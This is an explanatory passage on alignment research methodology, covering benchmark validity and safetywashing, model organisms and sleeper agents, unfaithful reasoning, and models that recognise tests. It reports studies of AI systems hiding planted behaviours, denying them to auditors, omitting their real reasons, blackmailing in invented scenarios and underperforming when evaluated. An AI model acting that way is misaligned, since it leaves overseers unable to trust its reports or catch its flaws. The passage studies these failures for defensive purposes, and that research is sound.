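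In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, which measure targets such as "harmlessness". Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

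Safety benchmarks also often fail the convergent check. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same capability label ranked models consistently. But correlations between benchmarks with the same safety label (refusal, safety detection or bias) were often near or below zero, so a model that does well on one test of refusals may do badly on another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that how few harmful tasks a model completed had almost no relation to how well it recognised harmless behaviour in transcripts. This result held across the paper's full set of models but was unstable for smaller sets.

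Low agreement between two tests doesn't show which is wrong, and both may be measuring something real. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that safety depends on users and context as well as on the model, since the same ability can help a chemistry student or a poisoner. But when a developer reports progress on "refusal" from a single benchmark, the result may depend mostly on which benchmark they chose.

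### Safety scores that follow general capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability tests and found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a capability score. They then calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark's ranking of the models and the capability ranking, where 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse.

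| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
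| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated highly with general capabilities. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and by that standard the safety benchmarks ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench looked much like additional capability tests. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

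The formula used to score calibration can determine how closely the score tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always gives 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets a better Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Its score is 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the other model, and lower is better. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

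Critics commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary, questioned the correlations. One objected that they reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work, which would produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. A researcher could also lower a correlation by choosing models with more safety training. A co-author of the paper agreed that the figures depend on the models and capability tests chosen, but defended them as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow. The team wrote in the summary that it expects the sycophancy correlation to change.

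A high correlation may also be good news, if the safety property really does improve with capability. Ren and colleagues accept this and conclude that, in that case, safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve by default. That is sensible if the benchmark captures the property, but according to the summary, a highly correlated benchmark might not. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

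### Better scores and several proxies

One response is to build a better metric before working on methods. Wei titled one of his 2025 notes "Measurement is all you need". Ren's team recommends benchmarks that control for capability by design, because researchers tend to ignore usage rules such as "compare methods only on the same model".

The chatbot team could average the share of right answers the model keeps and the share of wrong answers it corrects. The trained model then scores 77%, the prompted one 69% and the untrained one 67.5%. A model that never changes its answer no longer gets the best score. It gets 50%, as does one that always gives in. The average is the single number Wei wants, but it gives both kinds of error equal weight. That is a judgment about what matters to users, so the team should report the two parts as well.

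The team could also use several proxy tasks, as Neel Nanda's interpretability group did. It would improve the model on one task and only occasionally check it on others, such as responding to a document that contradicts its answer or shortening an email when asked. If the averaged score rises but nothing else improves, the model has probably only gotten better at the test. The proxies need different weaknesses, because five tests that all reward stubbornness are little better than one. Every few months, the team could also check the proxies against the goal itself by giving people questions with known answers and counting how many finish the conversation with the right one. This is too slow for choosing between 150 variants, but it can show whether the quick tests are still reliable.

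### Working by counterexample

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, can get quick feedback on a training method without running experiments. In *My research methodology*, he describes alternating between proposing a method and looking for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds even one, he rejects the method. Finding a story is often faster than working out how the method would behave in practice, and he can consider extreme, simple cases because he wants a method that works even in those.

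In Christiano's first example, an AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. He imagines that this AI understands the world better than its raters do. Some plan would let it take control of the cameras without the raters noticing and show them a convincing fiction. The fiction looks better than any real outcome, so the AI chooses that plan. Christiano doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but it is consistent with what he knows about the world, so he looks for another method.

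He also tests the stories. He objected to a later proposal by imagining an AI that simulated the world atom by atom, then realised that this was impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. A weaker version of the objection still held, in which the AI reasons with concepts that are merely unfamiliar to people.

A few minutes of looking for a counterexample would have shown the chatbot team that a model could do well on its tests by accepting any answer a user supplies. The team learned this from Tran's experiments instead. The new average score needs the same fix, a test in which users supply wrong answers.

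Ren and colleagues distrust abstract arguments as a guide to safety research. Robustness on one older text benchmark had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while robustness to three kinds of jailbreak had correlations between −28% and −43%, even though people can make similar arguments that all kinds of robustness to attack are distinct from capability. This is good evidence against using arguments alone to predict how typical networks behave. It is weaker evidence against Christiano's approach, because he asks only whether a failure is possible.

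Christiano's standard can also reject a method that would work in every situation that actually arises, and a researcher may miss a story of how a method could fail through lack of imagination. He put the chance of finding a method that meets the standard at 25% to 50%, and thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter. He therefore favoured doing theoretical and empirical work in parallel.

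### Which safety work has a usable metric

In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of safety research: work that improves a clear metric, work that resembles ordinary empirical science, and conceptual work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing.

| Work | How researchers can judge it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | Share of attacks that fail | A count of harmless requests the model also refuses |
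| Calibration | Gap between stated confidence and accuracy | Little, for questions with known answers |
| Reducing sycophancy | Flip rate and correction rate | How often real users are right |
| Explaining a network's internals | Predicted effects of deleting parts, proxy tasks | An agreed measure of understanding |
| Detecting hidden goals | Success on models with planted goals | Evidence about goals nobody planted, in models that may behave differently when tested |
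| Threat models and overall safety plans | Argument | A test that could settle disagreements |

Researchers studying a network's internals or hidden goals can make progress without one score to measure it. Carlsmith notes that biologists and physicists also ask whether an experiment was well designed, what else could explain the result and what an explanation predicts, and that people have a fairly strong record of answering such questions. The most informative control in the emergent misalignment study involved no benchmark. An explanation beats a baseline here if it correctly predicts something that a simpler explanation gets wrong. Researchers can still fail fast by starting with the experiment most likely to refute their idea.

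Carlsmith thinks people are much worse at judging conceptual work than empirical work, and points to the long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics. But some conceptual work becomes testable later. Early proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors relied on argument alone, but researchers can now test versions of them on existing models. Someone choosing between two conceptual projects could therefore ask which is more likely to lead to an experiment.

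## When today's feedback does not show later behaviour

Suppose the chatbot team now has a score it trusts, and its trained model scores well. The score measures one model in one set of tests, so it doesn't show how the chatbot will treat real users or whether the same training will work on next year's model. Most machine learning teams can release a system, watch what goes wrong and fix it. Some alignment researchers think this approach won't work for the worst AI failures.

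### Problems that iteration cannot fix

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argues that if this process is enough to align AI, people will probably manage it. A catastrophe is therefore most likely in worlds where the process fails, so he thinks researchers should concentrate on those.

Trial and error does not work if the first serious failure is irreversible, for example because AI abilities jump suddenly and the first system after the jump has to be right. It also does not work if the problem stays hidden. An AI might behave well in order to deceive people, but problems can stay hidden without that intention. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They remove the messages, and the software keeps failing silently. Slow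 harm is also hard to see. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test could not have revealed damage that took decades of widespread use to appear.

Wentworth thinks training on human feedback works like the executive's bonus, because it removes the problems people notice and leaves the rest. The chatbot team could run into the same problem by training against its AI reader. Suppose the untrained model flips 320 times in 800 conversations, and the reader detects 288 of these flips. Training then removes 95% of the detectable flips and none of the others, leaving about 14 detectable flips and 32 undetectable ones. The true flip rate falls from 40% to about 6%, but the reader now misses about seven flips in ten instead of one in ten, so it is much less useful for finding those that remain.

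One objection is that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that this does lead to disasters, but that it was hard to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology.

Even if Wentworth is right about where the danger lies, the choice of what to work on also depends on how much progress anyone can make without feedback. Suppose there is a 60% chance that iteration works, with a 5% risk of catastrophe in that case, and a 40% chance that it fails, with a 50% risk. Failed iteration then accounts for 20 percentage points of risk and successful iteration for only 3. But a project that removes a tenth of the smaller risk reduces total risk by 0.3 points, while one that removes a hundredth of the larger risk reduces it by 0.2.

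### Building the failure on purpose

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano replied to a similar argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn something before it. Researchers can already study small versions of the problems, including AI systems that change their behaviour to look aligned. But he cautions that the evidence doesn't clearly show which of these small versions are good analogies. Companies can also build valuable products without solving the problem, so nothing forces them to find out in time.

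In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues proposed creating such failures deliberately. A model organism, named after the mice and flies that biologists study, is an AI model that researchers train or prompt to have a particular flaw. Because they know the flaw is there, they can measure whether a method detects or removes it. The "sleeper agents" project did this, and Perez says standard safety training failed to remove the planted behaviour in some cases.

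Hubinger's team describes four degrees of realism in demonstrations of misbehaviour. In the least realistic, researchers explicitly train or tell a model to misbehave. In the second, they use a set-up that makes misbehaviour likely. In the third, the misbehaviour arises in ordinary training, and in the fourth, it arises in training designed to prevent it. The first degree shows only that the behaviour is possible, while the fourth would show that it may occur even when developers try to avoid it.

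Hubinger thinks the hard problems still lie ahead. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that the misaligned models seen so far were easy to catch because they stated their bad reasons openly and misbehaved in invented scenarios. He expects more capable models to hide misalignment better. He worries most about training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as a company director does, because such training rewards gaining resources and power. In early 2024, he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20% to 25%. He still recommends model organisms because they give researchers "a testing ground for iteration" on problems they can't yet observe naturally.

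Wentworth and the empirical researchers therefore disagree mainly about whether early failures resemble later ones. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) asks whether developers could start with a model that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully extend that behaviour to all other situations. It answers hesitantly and warns that trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless and probably fail.

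Researchers can't compare today's failures with future ones, but they can check whether results carry over from one planted flaw to another. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and tried to make the models in each group show the quirk equally often. The training method still strongly affected how well tools that read a model's internal activity could detect the quirk. The quirk was often harder to detect when the team mixed it into the model's original training instead of adding it to a finished model, which is the usual practice.

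A flaw that develops during ordinary training is probably more like the mixed-in quirk, so tests on standard model organisms may make detection look too easy. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking whether a model organism's internal activity and written reasoning look natural. Failure on an unrealistic model organism can still rule out a detection method, but success on one is weaker evidence that the method works.

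### Explanations that leave out the reason

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The chatbot team might read this text to find out why the model gives in, but the text can leave out the real reason.

Researchers test this by giving a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints that had changed their answers ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. For hints about what the user believed, the kind closest to the chatbot's problem, the average was 53.9%.

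The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

Which text a person reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the models' thinking with the answers that users see, and found that the two diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had worked. The figure ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses a more direct design. Researchers insert a reason into the model's thinking, such as a dislike of Einstein, so they know it was there, and then check whether the model reports it afterwards.

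The chatbot team can borrow the basic design. Suppose the model changes its answer 48% of the time when users claim to be professors and 30% of the time when the same users make the same objection without the claim. The claim then causes an 18-point increase, even if only a fifth of the model's explanations mention it. The explanations are still worth reading because a sentence like "this user is a professor, so I should agree" reveals a problem, though its absence is weak evidence that there isn't one.

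### Models that recognise tests

Reading outputs is also less informative if the model behaves differently in tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on the internal activity of six open models. At the best layer, the probes separated test questions from real users' messages with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it suspected a test. The probes may partly have detected style, because test questions are written differently from ordinary messages.

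Some models do mention their suspicions. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because it mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. A model that stops mentioning tests may not have stopped recognising them, though. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute:

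| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Someone who counted only spontaneous mentions would think the problem had almost disappeared. The second measure isn't perfect either, because the question may make the model think of a test.

Donnelly's team built a model organism to find out whether internal activity could settle such cases. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The team then used the symbol to label each conversation and checked whether other methods could predict the label. They tried ten probes, 22 measures based on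 another tool, and a model trained to answer questions about internal activity, but none worked reliably.

This was meant to be an easy case because the model organism relied on obvious cues. When told that it belonged to the invented family, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on a standard knowledge exam, but to only 2.6% of its answers to one set of harmful requests. A differently trained model organism might give a different result, as Szablewski's results suggest.

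One remedy is to test models on records of real conversations, because these contain fewer artificial cues. Hubinger recommends this but expects models to recognise such records eventually, since they always describe the past. The chatbot team could replay real users' objections, with personal details removed, and compare the flip rate with the rate from its own questions.

### Will a simple method keep working?

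On today's chatbot, one sentence in the prompt gives nearly the same flip rate as 30 hours of training. Under the usual rule, the team would choose the prompt, but they also need to know whether the prompt will work on a more capable model and whether anyone would notice if it stopped working.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of target can matter. The researchers trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and to deny having it. An AI investigator with an ordinary chat window identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

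Most of that gain came from models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. On those models, the tool raised the success rate to more than 80%. The gain largely disappeared for models that had learned from example conversations and had also received the stronger training against confessing. Tools that helped on easy models often made the investigator worse on hard ones, so a researcher who tested only the easy models could well have chosen the wrong tool.

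The chatbot team can test its own simple method in three ways:

1. Run the same prompt on older and newer versions of the chatbot without rewording it. Suppose the prompt gave a flip rate of 12% on last year's model and gives 22% on this year's, while training gave 21% and now gives 20%. Two versions are too few to establish a trend, but the team should keep the training method in reserve.
2. Make the target harder on purpose. If the team relies on a probe to detect flips, it can train a copy of the chatbot to flip without setting off the probe, and see how much training that takes.
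3. Write down a prediction for the next model before its release, then test the prompt and the probe on it before relying on either.

The same tests can justify staying with the simple method. If a prompt works equally well on four generations of models and on copies trained to resist it, researchers need a better reason to pursue a complicated alternative than the chance that it will be needed one day.

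### Doubting good news as well as bad

Leo Gao advises suspecting a bug when a result is shocking. In alignment research, the test set-up can also produce alarming behaviour. Models have resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios, and Hubinger thinks this comes from a character based on fiction about AI. If so, a scenario that reads like a thriller may help cause the blackmail. Researchers can test this by rewriting the scenario as a dull office memo, giving the model the same choice, and checking whether it still resorts to blackmail.

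Researchers disagree about whether models behave better because they recognise a test, so neither answer should be assumed without checking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress talk of being tested, which in some cases made the model more likely to take misaligned actions. Donnelly and colleagues also cite Aranguri and Bloom, who found that models which mention being tested often behave more safely. But when Knecht and colleagues added or removed such statements in open models' reasoning, they found at most small effects on the answers.

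Both results have other possible explanations. Altering a model's internal activity can damage it, and Heidari's team found that one of their models returned empty answers under some settings. A rise in bad behaviour might therefore come from the damage, which researchers can check by making an equally large change in a random direction. The result from Knecht's team is reassuring, but if stated reasoning can omit what drives an answer, removing a sentence about tests may leave the model's recognition of the test intact.

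The answer may also depend on the behaviour and the model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting tests and behaving differently, but it studied the change in behaviour in depth in just one model. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), models that were told they were being evaluated distorted information less and took fewer risky paths, but also underperformed slightly more. In a test for dangerous abilities, underperformance would make a model look safer than it is.

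A model can score better on a test for misbehaviour just because it recognises more of the test situations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it believes are real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 12.5% of tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8.9%. If its successor recognises 45.5% and is otherwise identical, they will measure 5.9%. The measured rate falls by a third, but real users will see no difference. Before accepting such an improvement, researchers should repeat the test with fewer artificial cues and on a model with a planted flaw, to confirm that the test can still detect misbehaviour.

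### Which rules carry over to alignment research

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Work on something that would matter if it succeeded | Carries over | The easiest problems to measure may not be the most dangerous |
| Read a few papers closely, then start | Carries over | Related fields have already studied some of the failures, such as backdoors |
| Write down what you expect | Carries over | Predictions about the next model test whether today's results transfer |
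| Find out cheaply whether the doubtful parts can work | Carries over with a change | A planted flaw can quickly rule out a method, but success on it proves less |
| Start with a simple baseline | Carries over with a change | The baseline also has to work on newer models and ones trained to resist it |
| Shorten the feedback loop | Misleads when harm is hidden, slow or irreversible | Fast iteration removes visible problems and can leave the rest harder to find |
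| Read the raw data | Carries over with a change | Models can omit their real reasons or recognise the test, so researchers also have to vary the input |
| Run sanity checks before trusting a result | Carries over with a change | Reassuring results need the same checks as alarming ones |
| Keep track of results that do not fit | Carries over | A small oddity may be the only early sign of a serious failure |
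| Do not drop a problem too soon | Carries over with a change | A problem that no longer appears in tests may still exist |

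## How strong the evidence for the advice is

Most of the rules come from successful researchers, and people listen to them mainly because of that success. The advice is therefore prone to survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from those who succeeded. Suppose 1,000 young researchers follow a risky rule, such as always working on ideas that others call hopeless, and 10 become famous. Another 1,000 follow a steady rule, such as improving methods that already work, and 2 become famous. Years later, students ask the 12 famous researchers for advice. Ten recommend the risky rule, and the students never hear from the 990 who followed it and didn't become famous.

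The ten's advice is reasonable in this example, because the risky rule makes fame five times as likely as the steady rule does. But the students would hear the same advice if 10,000 people had followed the risky rule and ten had become famous. Its success rate would then be 0.1%, half that of the steady rule. To judge the rule, the students need to know how many people tried it.

They also need to know what happened to everyone else. Suppose the two groups of 1,000 ended up like this:

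| Outcome | Risky rule | Steady rule |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 10 | 2 |
| Solid career | 400 | 800 |
| Left research | 590 | 198 |

If a student values fame as much as V solid careers and places no value on leaving research, the risky rule is worth 10V + 400 per 1,000 people and the steady rule is worth 2V + 800. The risky rule is better only if V is above 50. A funder who wants a few breakthroughs might accept that tradeoff, but most students probably wouldn't.

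Even if the records are complete, the rule may not have caused the success. Suppose 100 of the people who chose the risky rule were exceptionally talented and had an 8% chance of fame whichever rule they followed, while everyone else in both groups had a 0.2% chance. The risky group would still produce about ten famous researchers and the steady group two, even though the rule made no difference.

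Advice to persist with an unpopular idea is especially vulnerable to survivorship bias. Hinton persisted with both neural networks and capsules, but people ask for his advice because of neural networks, which have been far more successful. A researcher who had persisted only with capsules would rarely be asked for advice.

### Memory, circumstances and untested claims

Advisers may also misremember what they did. Published accounts of the discovery of grokking disagree about who noticed it, only a few years later. Even people who remember an event correctly may not know why they made a good decision. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses who could detect dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests did, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and found cues that were missing from the medical literature,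 a few of them the opposite of the signs in adults. If the nurses had written general advice, they might have left out these cues, the most useful part.

Advice can also suit the adviser's circumstances better than the reader's. A laboratory that starts 20 independent projects, each with a 5% chance of a breakthrough, has a 64% chance of at least one, while a student with time for only two such projects has a 10% chance. The laboratory's director can sincerely recommend risky projects and point to a good record, but a student who follows that advice has a much higher risk of ending up without a breakthrough.

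Some researchers claim benefits for their advice that nobody has tested. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt expects his approach to "at least double your productivity" if you aren't already doing something similar. His evidence is his own record before and after adopting it, which is hard to interpret because people tend to look for a new method after a bad year. Suppose researchers finish two projects a year on average, and the number in any one year varies by chance. About 14% will finish none this year. If they then adopt a method that does nothing, they will still finish two projects on average next year, and many will credit the method for the improvement.

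The arithmetic behind Steinhardt's approach is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a gain of that size. Putting tasks in the best order reduced the expected time by a factor of 1.8 in the chatbot project, 1.4 in one of his own examples and 1.02 in another. The gain could be larger in projects that have more parts or in which researchers test the doubtful parts early. Steinhardt expects most of the benefit to come from this early testing.

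An experiment could show whether the method makes researchers more productive. If researchers ordinarily finish two projects a year and those using the method finish four, randomly assigning about 16 people to each group for a year would give a 90% chance of a difference larger than two standard errors. Detecting a 20% improvement as reliably would require about 300 people in each group. Both sample sizes would need to be larger in practice because researchers differ in speed, but a doubling should be fairly easy to detect.

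### Whether top performers give better advice

*Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) tested advice from good and bad performers in a series of studies with 8,693 participants. In the main game, players had 60 seconds to form as many words as possible from a board of letters. One hundred people played six rounds and then wrote advice for future players (Association for Psychological Science, *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*). The researchers randomly assigned another 2,085 people to receive either one adviser's advice after their first round or no advice.

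The best players thought they had given the best advice, and people who received it thought it had helped them more. But on average, their advice was no more helpful than anyone else's. A similar study with darts produced a similar result. Two assistants rated the advice on seven properties, such as how clear and how authoritative it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice, and that number did not correlate with how much the advice actually helped.

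The researchers suggest that skilled players may leave out basics they no longer think about, or may not be good at explaining what they know. A beginner may also be unable to use many suggestions at once. These problems could easily affect essays about research, which often contain dozens of tips. But the word game lasts minutes, far less time than a research career. The Psychologist points out that players with more time might have benefited from the longer advice, and that the researchers don't claim performance is never a sign of good advice. The study is a reason to judge advice separately from the fame of the person giving it.

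### When expert intuition deserves trust

Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions by intuition, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails. When they worked together, they expected to disagree but mostly didn't. In their view, people can develop reliable intuitions if their situation has regular patterns that predict what will happen, and if they get long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses can often meet both conditions. Stock pickers and people who forecast political events many years ahead can't, because the information available to them predicts almost nothing. Confidence is not a reliable sign of being right in either group.

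Designing experiments meets these conditions fairly well. If the loss shoots up during training, the learning rate is often too high, and a researcher can lower it and see the result within hours. Choosing projects meets them poorly, because feedback is rare and hard to interpret. The patterns a researcher has learned may also change, since an idea that fails on small models may work on large ones.

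Having more results makes it much easier to tell good judgment from luck. Suppose one researcher's choices succeed 50% of the time and another's succeed 30% of the time. If these are choices of project, at three a year, there is a 21% chance that the worse researcher does at least as well over four years. If they are choices of experiment, at 200 a year, the chance is below 1 in 10,000 after one year. Researchers can therefore learn fairly quickly whether they are good at choosing experiments, but may never get enough evidence about their choice of projects.

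A person may be an expert at one task and have little skill at a closely related one. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging unpaid bills but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A senior researcher who can find a bug in minutes may be just as confident about which field will matter in ten years, with much less reason to be.

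Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. One early twentieth-century doctor often predicted correctly which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he was probably infecting them. A researcher has a milder version of this problem if they try 20 useless prompts, pick the best scorer, and compare it with the original prompt on the same questions they used to pick it. The winner looks better nearly every time, so the researcher becomes more confident in their skill at writing prompts.

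When the useful patterns are weak, simple formulas often do better than experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which mechanical predictions were more accurate than people's in 63, about equally accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. Formulas can detect weak patterns and apply them consistently, whereas people often judge the same case differently on different days. If this also holds for research ideas, a model trained on many past results might predict success better than an experienced researcher.

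### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well researchers could predict which ideas from conference papers had worked better. Each question described two ideas from the same paper, such as two ways of bypassing a model's safeguards, and asked which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Twenty-five language processing researchers, five per topic, judged 45 pairs on topics they knew, spending an average of nine minutes on each pair.

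| Who predicted | Correct on the 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| The best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older papers | 64.4% |

The majority vote did no better than chance. The 60% isn't evidence of skill either, because the team chose the best expert on each topic after seeing the results. Each topic had about nine pairs, and the best of five people guessing independently on nine pairs would average 69%. The experts agreed with one another more than independent guessers would, so the fair baseline is somewhat lower than 69%.

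Forty-five pairs are also too few to measure the model's lead over people. The model got 64.4% right and people got 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs, or about 1.5 standard errors. The model's own ability is better established, because it got 77% right on the full set of 1,585 pairs. Without fine-tuning, leading models did little or no better than chance, even when they could search for papers. The fine-tuned system scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas that other researchers had recently tested.

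These results probably understate what experts can do. Every idea in the test was good enough to appear in a published comparison, so the test didn't measure how well experts reject obviously bad ideas. A researcher might be excellent at eliminating the worst 80 of 100 ideas and still be unable to rank the other 20.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also finds that small models trained on past results can match or beat leading general models at this task. It hasn't yet established how much such a model would help researchers shortlist ideas.

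### Whether safety researchers agree on good proposals

Safety proposals often have no benchmark that could settle which is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used the preferences of other researchers instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team checked each person's preferences against those of the other pair, who had not heard that person's discussion.

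| Judgments | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs selected for the benchmark | 77% |

Discussion didn't improve agreement overall. Only the confident judgments made after it clearly beat chance, and the 68% comes from 65 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The 77% is therefore the agreement rate on clear cases, and agreement on a typical pair of proposals would be lower.

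Researchers can have some skill even if their agreement is low. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better and each judge picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two judges then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 53% of the time, q could be about 62%, which is noticeably better than chance. But judges who share a mistaken belief can agree often and still be wrong.

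In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty or the chance of success. In another 17%, one person had misread the proposal. Some of the misreading may have been due to limited time, since the schedule allowed about six minutes alone with each proposal and four minutes to discuss it. A researcher choosing their own project would spend much longer.

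The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen preference in 60% of the benchmark pairs, and almost all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 matched it in 69% of pairs where the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to.

Baig and colleagues also cite TastyBench, a 2025 test in which models had to rank reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they gathered citations, given only a summary of each. Leading models did badly, but the test had no human scores for comparison. Citations are also a doubtful standard, since a paper can attract them by being on a popular topic.

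### Choosing the next experiment

Those tests don't let anyone run an experiment before deciding. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well people and models choose successive experiments. The person or model describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the score, and the cycle repeats for up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts.

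The team recruited 24 experts from organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had at least two attempt each task. It used the best attempt on each task as the human baseline and compared the computing time needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = hours the best expert needs / hours the model needs.

A model has a multiplier of 2 if it takes 20 hours to reach the score an expert reached in 40. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison was demanding for the model because the team averaged six of its runs on each task but kept only the best human attempt. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

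The tasks provided accurate scores, usually within ten minutes. On four tasks, the team hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the model was at a disadvantage because the experts had seen their scores. The tasks also don't involve choosing a problem. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 model submissions and found none with an important component that was new to the literature, but the experts' submissions had none either.

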